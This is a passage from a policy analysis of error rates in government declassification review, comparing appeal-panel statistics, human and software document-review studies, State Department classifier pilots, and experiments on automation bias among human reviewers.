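The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has often overruled agencies that refused to declassify a record. Between May 1996 and September 2012 it ruled on 1,358 documents, declassifying 354 in full and 564 in part, according to ISOO's 2012 report. It fully upheld the agency on the other 440, or 32 percent. *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, put the total through fiscal 2015 at over 2,400 documents, with more information released from over 1,800 of them.

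The rate has varied widely from year to year. The table draws on an ISOO release for 1998 and 1999, ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), and later government figures.

| Period | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to September 1999 | 55 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| Fiscal 2012 | 163 | 39% | 53% | 8% |
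| Fiscal 2017 | 338 | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Agencies appear to have done much better in 2019 than in 2017, but a few large appeals can change the result. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that 18 of that year's 33 documents came from one appeal about military intelligence on Iraq. The public also hasn't always had the figures. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that ISOO's report for 2018 left out how often the panel had overruled agencies. A presentation by ISCAP (2019) later gave the numbers.

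The panel's record overstates how often agencies wrongly withhold documents, mainly because people choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose an agency withholds 10,000 documents, 500 of them wrongly. Researchers who know the subject appeal 100 refusals, and 70 of these turn out to be wrong. The panel would overrule the agency 70 percent of the time, although only 5 percent of its refusals were mistaken. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reported that a core group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals before the panel, so this kind of selection is likely.

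A partial reversal may also be small. If the panel releases one more paragraph of a 50-page report, the report counts as declassified in part, though the agency may have been right about the rest.

Long delays also mean that a reversal doesn't prove the original reviewer was wrong. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents in an appeal numbered 2008-026, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026). If the number gives the year of filing, the panel judged the documents 18 years after the appeal arrived, and something that was dangerous to release in 2008 could have become harmless by 2026.

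Many of the panel's pending cases have no original decision to reverse. More than half of its docket of over 1,200 appeals exists because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under procedures that ISOO adopted in August 2026, the panel can vote to send such cases back to the agency. If the panel's future statistics cover only cases in which an agency refused declassification, they will be better evidence of how often reviewers make mistakes.

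Even perfect appeal statistics wouldn't measure wrongful release, because requesters don't appeal when an agency gives them a document. Someone who used the panel's record to argue that people are worse reviewers than software would be comparing only how often each wrongly withholds documents.

### Evidence from lawyers' document reviews

In lawsuits and government investigations, companies must hand over documents relevant to a request. Lawyers may have to search millions of files, and researchers have measured how well people and software do this work. The two best-known comparisons are from 2010 and 2011, before large language models, so their results for software are outdated, but their results for people are less so.

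In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published a test based on a real case. Verizon had employed 225 lawyers to review about 1.6 million documents for the Justice Department's inquiry into its purchase of MCI, another telephone company. The researchers had two new teams of people review 5,000 of the documents again, and two companies classified the same 5,000 with software.

In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared how well people and software identified relevant emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They used results from a 2009 exercise at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which participants searched for emails relevant to several mock legal requests. A senior lawyer defined relevance for each request and settled disputes. Grossman and Cormack chose five requests for which a team using software had done well, and compared that team's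 results with those of the law students and professional reviewers who had judged emails without software.

| Study | Who did the review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Human team A | 49% | 20% |
| 2010 | Human team B | 54% | 18% |
| 2010 | Software C | 46% | 27% |
| 2010 | Software D | 53% | 30% |
| 2011 | People without software, average of five requests | 59% | 32% |
| 2011 | People using software, average of five requests | 77% | 85% |

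The 2010 figures measure how closely each team or program matched Verizon's original lawyers, who may have been wrong themselves. The new human teams marked two to three times as many documents relevant as the original lawyers had. If the original lawyers were too strict, the new teams' precision was higher than measured.

The most telling comparison in that study is between the two new teams, since it doesn't depend on the original review. Both teams chose only 28 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. They agreed on about 70 percent of all the documents, but that figure is higher only because most of the documents were irrelevant. The programs matched the original review about as well as the new teams did on recall and somewhat better on precision, but this doesn't show that software was more accurate than people.

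The 2011 study had a better standard of correctness, because a senior lawyer had ruled on disputed emails. But that process may have favored the teams with software, who could appeal to the lawyer when they disagreed with a reviewer's judgment. Cormack had also helped run the University of Waterloo team, which provided the software results for four of the five requests. Because he and Grossman chose successful teams, the study could show what good software review achieved but not what a typical agency should expect. The difference in average recall was small enough to be due to chance, unlike the difference in precision.

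The precision of the people working without software ranged from 5 to 89 percent, and their recall from 25 to 80 percent, depending on the request. They did best on a request for emails about fantasy football and football betting, where they about equaled the team using software. When William Webber re-examined the data in 2011, he also found large differences between individual reviewers, the best of whom could compete with the software. An average for "human review" therefore doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the reviewer and the clarity of the instructions.

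### Applying these results to classified records

Declassification reviewers who did no better than the 2011 averages would release 41 of every 100 secrets, and about two thirds of the records they withheld would be harmless.

Those numbers should not go into a cost estimate for a mandate. A lawyer learns a new subject for each case, while a declassification reviewer may look for the same kinds of secrets for years with an approved guide. Declassification reviewers also have much more to fear from a leak than from an unnecessary refusal, so they probably withhold when in doubt. That would give them higher recall than the lawyers, possibly with even lower precision.

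The disagreement between readers and the benefit of a clear question are more likely to carry over. Whether a cable names a nuclear storage site is a clear question, like the one about fantasy football, and reviewers who know the subject should mostly agree. Whether its release would seriously harm relations with a foreign government is much vaguer. A human review mandate would probably produce more consistent results for the first kind of secret than for the second.

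Adding readers would not solve the problem of disagreement, because it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. For example, assume each reader catches 60 percent of the secrets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless records, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the agency withholds any record that a reader flags, two readers would together catch 84 percent of the secrets, up from 60, but wrongly flag 19 percent of the harmless records, up from 10.

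| Readers per record | Secrets released | Harmless records withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 41% |

With five readers, almost no secrets get out, but the agency withholds four in ten of its harmless records. Real readers share training and guides, so a fifth reader would probably catch fewer additional secrets than the table implies. The agency could withhold fewer harmless records by having a senior reviewer settle disagreements instead of letting any one reader block release, but that reviewer would sometimes release a secret that a more junior colleague had caught.

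## Measuring how often software makes mistakes

Most published error rates for declassification software measure how often the program repeats a human reviewer's decision, so they have the same weakness as comparisons between two reviewers. The rates can still show which errors a program tends to make, as long as the reader knows whose decisions the testers used and which records they left out.

### How the software reaches a decision

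A classifier is a program that learns to sort records by using examples people have already sorted. The State Department's data scientists trained theirs on cables from 1995 and 1996, along with the reviewers' decisions. The simplest classifiers count the words in each record and give every word a weight, which is higher for words more common in records that reviewers withheld. To score a new record, the program adds up the weights of the record's words and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

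A document's subject can strongly predict how it was classified. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) examined State Department cables from the 1970s. Officials had marked 46 percent of the cables indexed under "missiles" as Secret, but only 7 of the 7,157 indexed under "textiles". Software can use such differences to classify documents without being given a definition of a secret.

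A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can work from written rules instead. An agency gives it a cable and the relevant entries from a declassification guide, then asks whether any entry applies and why. If the guide changes, the agency can edit the instructions rather than collect thousands of new examples. Running such models on secret records is also becoming more practical. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put their AI on its classified networks.

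Researchers at the University of Maryland, working with the Pentagon, have tried to combine written rules with smaller models. Their slides for the Department of Defense (2024) describe a language model as a "black box" whose answers are hard to explain and errors hard to fix. They propose a separate model for each exemption in a guide. In a demonstration on unclassified documents from the Vietnam War, one rule looked for Agent Orange or napalm and another for references to neutral countries. A reviewer could hover over a highlighted passage to see why the software had flagged it. The slides also show a cable that the State Department's model couldn't classify, for which the Maryland tools suggested a specific exemption. Identifying an exemption would help legally, because a high score is not a ground for withholding anything.

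The answers that testers should treat as correct depend on the software's design. Testers usually compare a classifier's output with past decisions that were not in its training data. A model that follows a guide is better compared with experts who apply the same guide to the same records. Both comparisons measure agreement with people, not whether a release would do harm.

### A test on nearly a million cables

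Souza and colleagues used 981,083 State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 to train and test their software, keeping the test cables out of the training. The software used the words of each cable, its subject line, its sender and recipient, the responsible office and two sets of index terms. It combined seven kinds of classifier and gave more weight to the more reliable ones.

The results depended on what counted as sensitive. Officials in the 1970s marked cables Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified, and Limited Official Use had no clear definition.

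| Markings that counted as sensitive | Recall | Other cables wrongly flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, Confidential and Limited Official Use | 90% | 19% | 89% | 87% |
| Secret and Confidential | 78% | 8% | 84% | 87% |
| Secret and Confidential, with Limited Official Use left out of the test | 92% | 6% | 93% | 93% |
| Secret only | 62% | 1% | 80% | 97% |

The last row has the highest accuracy and the worst recall. The software missed 38 percent of the Secret cables, but only about 6 percent of all the cables were Secret, so a program that flagged nothing would have been almost 94 percent accurate.

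The study's summary reports that the software found 90 percent of classified cables with "<11% false positives". The second figure is the share of flagged cables that were harmless. It is easily mistaken for the share of harmless cables that the software flagged, which was 19 percent.

A bigger problem for declassification is that the study predicted how officials had originally marked each cable, not whether it still needed protection. The government had already released every cable in the test in full. An office that withheld whatever the program flagged would have kept back roughly 620,000 cables that the government considered safe to release. The test also left out the cables most likely to contain information that still needed protection, because the researchers had no text for another 410,539 cables that the government was still withholding, many of them for personal privacy.

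Some of the disagreements counted as software mistakes turned out to be human errors. The software flagged hundreds of cables that the database wrongly listed as unclassified, including one on Japanese sensitivities about American inspection of nuclear facilities. It also flagged cables that officials had actually left unclassified but that experts with security clearances thought highly sensitive for their time. One reported what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

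Souza and colleagues argued that a classifier can't be more accurate than the consistency of its training data allows. That limit applies to its measured score, but its real accuracy could be somewhat better, because occasional human mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of examples. A mistake that all reviewers make doesn't cancel out, and the software learns it as a rule.

Other errors occurred because the text left out relevant facts. One Secret cable only confirmed a hotel reservation in Egypt for two visitors. The researchers suggested that such a message might be secret because of the travelers' mission, which the cable doesn't mention.

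### A million records with few secrets

The 2016 precision figures would be much lower in an ordinary collection of old records, where sensitive records are rarer. Suppose an agency has 1,000,000 records, 2 percent of them sensitive, and its program finds 90 percent of the sensitive records but wrongly flags 11 percent of the harmless ones. The 11 percent is an assumption for this example, not a result from the study.

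| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 107,800 | 125,800 |
| Passed for release | 2,000 | 872,200 | 874,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 14 percent of the flagged records are sensitive, so most of the records a reviewer reads will be false alarms. If the law requires people to check only flagged records, the 2,000 sensitive records that the software did not flag will be released.

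If each record takes two minutes, as assumed earlier for cables, reading the flagged records would take about 2.8 reviewer-years. Reading the rest would take another 19.4, and reviewers would find at most one sensitive record in every 437.

The false alarms are so common because harmless records outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to 1. In the broadest of the 2016 tests, more than 60 percent of the cables counted as sensitive, and precision was 89 percent. If the program kept the same recall and still wrongly flagged 19 percent of harmless records, its precision in this pile would be about 9 percent. An agency that quotes a precision figure should therefore also report what share of the test records were sensitive.

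### A test on White House papers

In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) tested software on the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision. The study is useful even though the privilege isn't a national security question, because it measured how the software performed on unfamiliar records.

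The researchers used papers from the Clinton White House that had belonged to two advisers, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Baron, a lawyer, labelled more than 2,700 paragraphs as privileged or not. The team reported a score called F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If precision and recall are both 70 percent, F1 is also 70 percent. The team compared each classifier with the crude approach of flagging every paragraph, which has perfect recall and poor precision.

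| Training papers | Test papers | Best classifier | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan's | Other Kagan papers | 70.3% | 49.3% |
| Kagan's | Rice's | 57.3% | 39.0% |
| Rice's | Kagan's | 53.8% | 49.3% |
| Rice's, without headers and signatures | Kagan's, without headers and signatures | 52.5% | 54.9% |

The software did much worse on papers from a different adviser. Once the team removed the headers and signature blocks, which were easy to recognize as not privileged, the best classifier trained on Rice's papers did no better than flagging everything. The classifiers also did poorly on new subjects. When the researchers trained them on every other topic and tested them on drug policy, two of the three scored lower than flagging everything would have.

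State's software could have this problem with newer cables. If a model were trained only on cables from the 1990s, its training data would include nothing about the September 11 attacks. The department can retrain the model, but would first need enough reviewed examples of the new topics.

Baron and a second lawyer each labelled the same batch of 447 paragraphs and disagreed about 75 of them, or 17 percent. After they discussed the disagreements, Baron changed 60 of his answers, mostly to withhold more. He had labelled the other batches alone, and they probably contain similar mistakes, which the tests treated as correct answers.

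The study also tested a simple keyword search. Baron chose words he expected to signal privileged advice, such as "recommendation" and "candid". In Kagan's papers, the search found only 32 percent of the privileged paragraphs. Of the 20 words that counted most heavily towards privilege in one trained classifier, only "option" was on his list. An agency that relies on an expert's list of sensitive terms should test how much sensitive material the list misses.

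### What these tests leave open about language models

These studies are out of date as measures of what software can do. Most of their classifiers used word counts, which largely ignore word order. Current language models can distinguish "the minister warned the general" from "the general warned the minister", but a program that relies on word counts can't. The 2016 software missed 10 percent of sensitive records, but Congress shouldn't assume that a language model would miss the same share.

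Some older problems would remain. A language model given only the hotel reservation still couldn't determine why the visitors were traveling. Baron and colleagues left out the legal question of whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm, because answering it requires knowledge of agency policy and current events. Declassification reviewers have to make that kind of judgment about every exemption.

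Testing a language model on old public records can also overstate its accuracy. The cables from the 1970s have been available for years with their original markings, so a model's developers may have included them in its training data. The model could then reproduce a memorized marking instead of deriving one from the text. A convincing test would use records that have never been public and have experts apply the guide without seeing the model's output.

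### State's test on the 1997 cables

The State Department calculated all the figures for its cable program itself, and none comes from an independent audit. The most detailed are in its *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a set of slides for a federal advisory committee. The slides compare the software's decisions on 78,023 cables from 1997 with decisions people had already made.

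The software withheld cables that scored above 0.90, released those below a lower cut-off and left the rest for people to review. The results slide gives the lower cut-off as 0.01, but the department's diagrams of the method show 0.10.

| Software's decision | Cables | Reviewers had released | Reviewers had withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Withhold | 883 | 164 | 719 |
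| Undecided | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

The approximate numbers follow from the department's statement that 3.47 percent of the cables were "truly exempt".

Charlston's statement that the software made correct declassification decisions 99.29 percent of the time comes from the first row, where 48,361 of its 48,707 release decisions matched the reviewers' decisions. But the other 346 cables were about 13 percent of all those the reviewers had withheld. They would have been released if people had read only the cables that the software left undecided or marked for withholding. None were released in this test, because people had already reviewed the 1997 cables.

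The department also reported that the software was 98.97 percent accurate, compared with 96.53 percent for releasing everything. The comparison is unfair because the higher figure covers only the cables on which the software made a decision. Releasing all of those cables would have been right 97.85 percent of the time, so the software's advantage was about 1.1 percentage points, not 2.4.

The error rate of about 1 percent was partly a choice. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data scientists, reports that the team used a test error rate of 1 percent to set the cut-offs. A cautious enough cut-off can make almost any classifier look accurate, because it leaves the hard cases undecided. The share of cases left undecided, 36 percent of the cables in this test, therefore matters as much as the error rate.

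Some of the reviewers may have been too cautious, so the 346 cables do not necessarily all contain secrets. Eric Stein, who oversaw the program, said some of the disagreements "weren't even review decisions" but problems with the data, ExecutiveGov reported. To find out which cables do contain secrets, the department could have senior reviewers judge all 346 again without seeing either earlier answer.

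If all 346 were real secrets, human review before release would have been fairly cheap. At $5 a check, with reviewers who catch 80 percent of secrets, preventing each release would have cost about $880. If only a tenth were real, it would have cost about $8,800.

The test also gives little information about how well the software protects other agencies' secrets. Charlston described the release pile as cables that needed no *State Department* exemption. If the software had passed our hypothetical cable for release, the test could have counted the decision as correct even though the CIA still had to rule on its paragraph. Missed referrals caused many of the mistaken releases that led to the 2006 audit, so a separate score for them would be valuable. According to State Department slides from June 2024, the department was still improving its model for referrals.

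### The 1998 cables

State first used the software for a live review in 2023, on 121,536 cables from 1998. Stehle and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The software marked about 60 percent of the cables for release and 1 percent for withholding, and left 39 percent undecided.
2. Reviewers checked 1,587 of the cables marked for release and all 1,427 marked for withholding. They agreed with 99.9 percent of the releases and 86.9 percent of the withholdings.
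3. The team retrained the software on the reviewers' answers. It now marked 91 percent of the cables for release and left only 8 percent undecided.
4. Reviewers checked 2,037 releases and 405 withholdings. They agreed with 99.5 percent of the releases but only 58.1 percent of the withholdings.

In the last step, the reviewers and the software agreed on 58.1 percent of withholdings, well below the 85 percent the team had expected. The team said that the reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance and that reminding them of the policy solved the problem. If so, the reviewers would have wrongly released many of the roughly 170 cables on which they disagreed with the software. A critic could reply that the software's own developers decided who was wrong. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the reviewers or the software made the mistakes, and only someone outside both groups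 could decide that.

The department's explanation also casts doubt on the 99.5 percent result from that step. Reviewers who were too willing to release cables might have approved some of the software's mistaken releases as well, which would make that figure too high.

Even a small disagreement rate matters with this many cables. The department accepted the software's decision on about 80 percent of them, or roughly 97,000, without having a person review them. If reviewers would have withheld 0.5 percent of those, the department missed about 490 sensitive cables, though sampling error means the number could be anywhere from about 230 to 880. The department withheld about 2,400 cables, or 2 percent of the total, so by this rough estimate it missed around one sensitive cable in six.

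The poster gives the review's accuracy as 99 percent, plus or minus 1. Since people and software together withheld only 2 percent of the cables, releasing every cable would have scored about 98 percent, at the bottom of that range.

### How much work the software saves

State Department officials have published different figures for agreement and for savings. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* (2023) quoted Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist. FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption* is by three department officials. The table lists their figures with the others, all of which come from the department.

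| Where the figures appeared | Agreement with reviewers | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | Around 96% | Up to 63% |
| FedScoop | Over 97% | Potentially over 65% of the workload |
| American Historical Association | 99.29% of releases, 81.43% of withholdings | Over 60% of labor |
| State Department slides, 2023 | 98.97% of the software's decisions | 63.56% of cables |
| Stehle and colleagues, second check | 99.5% of releases, 58.1% of withholdings | Over 80% of reviewers' time |

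Rayo's 96 percent is close to the score software would get by releasing everything, but the article doesn't explain how she calculated it. Most of the other differences come from counting different cables.

The savings figures also measure different things. The software decided 63.56 percent of the cables, but that would equal the share of time saved only if all cables took equally long to read. The undecided cables are probably harder, so people would save a smaller share of their time. Charlston's figure is more informative because it includes the data scientists' time.

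The best argument for the software may be the weakness of the process it replaced. According to FedScoop, about six reviewers worked through between 112,000 and 133,000 cables a year. They read the riskiest ones first, and in most years they couldn't finish, so some cables were presumably declassified unread under the 25-year rule. When someone asked Stein about the risk of mistaken releases, he replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" The old process must have released some secrets too, but no one seems to have counted them.

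The staffing figures also give a rough reading speed. Six people reviewing 120,000 cables would have to read 20,000 each, or one about every four and a half minutes in a working year of 1,500 hours. At that pace, the workload expected by 2030 would need about 33 reviewers, not the 14 estimated earlier at two minutes per cable. It would need even more in practice, since the team didn't finish the 120,000.

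The officials expected the software to save almost $8 million in labor over ten years. It cost $400,000 to develop, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*.

By June 2024 the software had processed 450,000 cables, but the slides that report this figure give no error rates. In May 2026 Timothy Kootz said that the department's tools review cables "faster and more consistently than a human team", according to Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026). He was speaking on a panel sponsored by a company that sells document software, and the article includes no accuracy figure. Consistency is an advantage because reviewers often disagree, but software can also make the same mistake consistently.

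### Tools at the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the CIA

The Maryland project's slides contain no error rates, but they set out which decisions its designers would leave to people. The software would first look for classification markings, then for other agencies' information, including nuclear and intelligence secrets that nobody had marked. It could apply some exemptions by itself, such as those that depend on a single keyword. Other exemptions "will always require human review", with the software supplying context. A review mandate could follow the same division, although the keyword results in the White House study are a reason to test even the simple rules.

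In May 2025 the researchers told the Public Interest Declassification Board that the project was ready for pilot testing, according to the board's *PIDB Executive Session held on May 21, 2025* (2025). They had earlier proposed a trial with the Energy Department to see whether the tools could help with the reviews for nuclear information that the Kyl and Lott amendments require. Such a trial would provide direct evidence on whether software can do a page-by-page review.

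The Energy Department has its own tool, Advanced Computer Tools to Identify Classified Information, which helps staff recognize information classified under the Atomic Energy Act. The Public Interest Declassification Board's report for 2024 mentions a briefing on the tool but no test results. The department already has the 489 documents that earlier reviewers released by mistake, so it could test the tool by mixing them with harmless files and counting how many of the 489 it finds. Most of them had faulty markings, so the test would also show whether the tool can recognize classified information without relying on correct markings.

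The CIA's demonstration of its tools to the Board in July 2025 is weaker evidence than State's tables. A demonstration can show that a tool works on chosen examples, but measuring its error rate requires running it on a known set of records and counting what it misses.

Lawrence reported that the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use in its October 2026 trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). In its August notice, the Air Force blamed the existing manual process for "high error rates", but press accounts of the notice give no number. Without that number, the trial could show that ACME makes mistakes but not whether it makes fewer than officials do.

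Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling by people. He also warned that the system might misclassify information faster than people do and questioned how short the trial seemed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions. Officials copy those decisions into later documents, so one wrong entry could lead them to mislabel thousands of records. Declassification reviewers would inherit those labels 25 years later, and so would any software trained on them.

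## Testing whether a human check catches the software's mistakes

Requiring human review is based on the assumption that a person and a program together make better decisions than the program alone. Separate error rates for people and for software can't show whether this is true, because a reviewer who sees the program's answer may stop looking for what it missed. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias.

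Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a correct suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overruled the system.

### Reviewers of British government records

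The experiment closest to reviewing old records for release took place at the University of Glasgow. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis asked eight people to review 60 government documents each for personal information and for anything that could harm Britain's international relations. All had a background in politics or international relations, but none was a professional reviewer. They received an hour's training and a manual that government experts had helped to write.

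The documents came in three batches of 20, each with five sensitive documents and 15 harmless ones. In one batch, participants had no help. In another, the screen showed a prediction for each document. These predictions were right for three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the 15 harmless ones. In the third, every prediction matched a government expert's judgment. The researchers simulated the predictions instead of running a real classifier. Participants saw each prediction before they read the document and knew it could be wrong.

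The table adds up the decisions of all eight participants.

| Predictions | Sensitive documents found, of 40 | Harmless documents passed, of 120 | Program alone | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 82 | – | 151 |
| Imperfect | 23 | 96 | 24 found, 96 passed | 260 |
| Perfect | 34 | 93 | 40 found, 120 passed | 244 |

The researchers scored participants by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sensitive documents they found and the share of harmless documents they passed. Without predictions, participants scored 0.50, the same as chance. They scored 0.69 with the imperfect predictions and 0.80 with the perfect ones. McDonald and colleagues concluded that software can make reviewers faster and more accurate, which matters to an agency whose staff already read every document.

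The participants did not improve on the program alone, which is the comparison that matters for a mandate. The imperfect program scored 0.70 by itself, about the same as the people using it. The perfect program would have done better without them, because they rejected 6 of its 40 correct warnings and flagged 27 harmless documents that it had passed.

The published results don't include how many of the imperfect program's misses the participants caught, but the totals limit the possibilities. The program found 24 sensitive documents and missed 16, while the participants using it found 23. They must therefore have rejected one more correct warning than the number of misses they caught. If they rejected correct warnings as often as in the perfect batch, they rejected about four and caught about three of the 16 misses. That is less than 20 percent, whereas people with no predictions found 33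 percent of the sensitive documents. The numbers are too small to prove automation bias, but they are consistent with it.

Participants also worked more slowly when they disagreed with the program. When they judged a document harmless, they worked at 288 words a minute if they agreed with the program and 188 if they disagreed. On a 500-word document, overruling a warning therefore took almost a minute longer than agreeing that there was nothing to protect. When they judged a document sensitive, the speeds were 165 and 116. Only some of these speeds differed from unaided speeds by a statistically significant amount, but a reviewer with a daily quota would have a reason to agree with the program.

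The comparison with unaided reading is weak because each batch contained different documents, and the batch without predictions may have been harder. The correct answer for each document was also one expert's opinion, and experts in an earlier Glasgow test had agreed with one another only moderately. Professional declassification reviewers know their subjects much better than these participants did and would presumably catch more mistakes.

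The same researchers had published the first results in *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019), so the two papers report a single experiment with eight people. Even so, *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that software substantially improves reviewers' accuracy and speed.

### Classifiers at a nuclear weapons laboratory

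*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports an experiment run by Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work for the Energy Department. It tested 14 derivative classifiers, technical experts whose job includes comparing documents with a classification guide to decide how to mark them. Each judged 24 one-paragraph excerpts about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

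Correct suggestions helped the classifiers tell classified excerpts from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse at it. The most dangerous case was when a machine-learning program labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and displayed a score and a list of key terms. The classifiers' accuracy on those excerpts was 25 percent lower than with no suggestion. Sandia withheld the underlying rates, so the drop could have been from 80 percent to 60, or from 40 to 30.

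A second program, which applied rules from the guide, did no measurable harm when it wrongly suggested "unclassified". It gave no supporting details in those cases. Stites and colleagues concluded that people are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it comes with more information. That may be right, but the programs differed in other ways. The design also implies that each classifier saw only two excerpts of each kind, which makes 28 judgments in all.

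In a second experiment, seven classifiers reviewed complete documents of up to 113 pages, with an interactive guide beside the text. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut review time by 42 percent. The effect of wrong suggestions is unknown, because the estimate ranged from an 85 percent drop in accuracy to a 113 percent gain. Participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. An agency therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to identify which decisions need another look.

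The people in this task and the rules they applied were closer to those in declassification than in the Glasgow task. But the classifiers had never used the programs before and couldn't consult colleagues as they would at work. Secrets were also far more common than in a release pile. Two thirds of the excerpts in the first experiment were classified, while only one in 437 of the records the software passes in the million-record example is sensitive. People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the secrets in a real release pile than in either laboratory study.

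### Evidence from other decisions

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. People and AI together tended to beat both only when the people alone were better than the AI alone.

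The Glasgow results fit this pattern, since the simulated program was more accurate than the unaided participants. An agency could make a rough forecast the same way, by first testing whether its reviewers or its software are more accurate on the records in question. The State Department's figures can't be used for this comparison, because they are based on the assumption that the reviewers' decisions are correct.

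Experiments on public-sector decisions have found less automation bias than these results might suggest. Participants who received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants also found no automation bias. But someone who accepts bad advice equally from both sources shows no automation bias on this measure and still fails to catch the software's mistake.

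In one of these experiments, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants didn't show this bias, but they took part soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful. Judging a teacher from a few pieces of evidence is very different from searching a cable for secrets, but if the effect carries over at all, reviewers might accept a warning too readily when a cable concerns a country they already distrust.

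The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the program. They could also see information about the family that the faulty scores didn't reflect. A declassification reviewer has a similar advantage only if they know something beyond the text of a cable, such as that a source named in it is still alive. The paper also cites research suggesting that people rely more on software when they are under time pressure or their tasks are complex, and both conditions apply to a reviewer facing a December deadline.

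### The effect on a million records

In the million-record example, the software passes 874,200 records for release, including 2,000 sensitive ones. Suppose a law requires a person to read all 874,200. The catch rates in the table are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured one on real records that software had passed for release.

| Who reads the passed records | Share of the 2,000 caught | Sensitive records released |
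|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2,000 |
| A reader who ignores the program's answer | 80% | 400 |
| A reader with some trust in the program | 60% | 800 |
| A reader with a lot of trust in the program | 50% | 1,000 |

The 60 percent row applies the Sandia drop of a quarter to a reader who would otherwise catch 80 percent. The reading takes 19.4 reviewer-years in every case and costs about $1.46 million at $50 an hour. Preventing one wrongful release costs about $910 if the reader catches 80 percent and $1,460 if automation bias cuts that to 50 percent. The bias therefore makes the check less cost-effective, but even the most trusting reader in the table prevents half the wrongful releases.

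The reader will also withhold some harmless records. If the reader withholds 2 percent of all harmless records, researchers lose access to about 17,400 of them in exchange for the protection of 1,000 to 1,600 sensitive ones.

In the table, the 18,000 sensitive records the program flagged are all assumed to stay closed. If a person can clear flagged records too, some of them will be released. The Glasgow participants rejected 15 percent of the perfect program's correct warnings. At that rate, reviewers would release 2,700 flagged sensitive records, more than the program missed. Professionals should do better, but if they caught only half the program's misses, wrongly clearing 5.6 percent of the flagged sensitive records would cancel the benefit. A mandate that gives a person the final say on every record could therefore release more sensitive records than the software alone. That could not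 happen under a rule that keeps a record closed unless the person and the program both agree to release it.

### Green's objection and the replies

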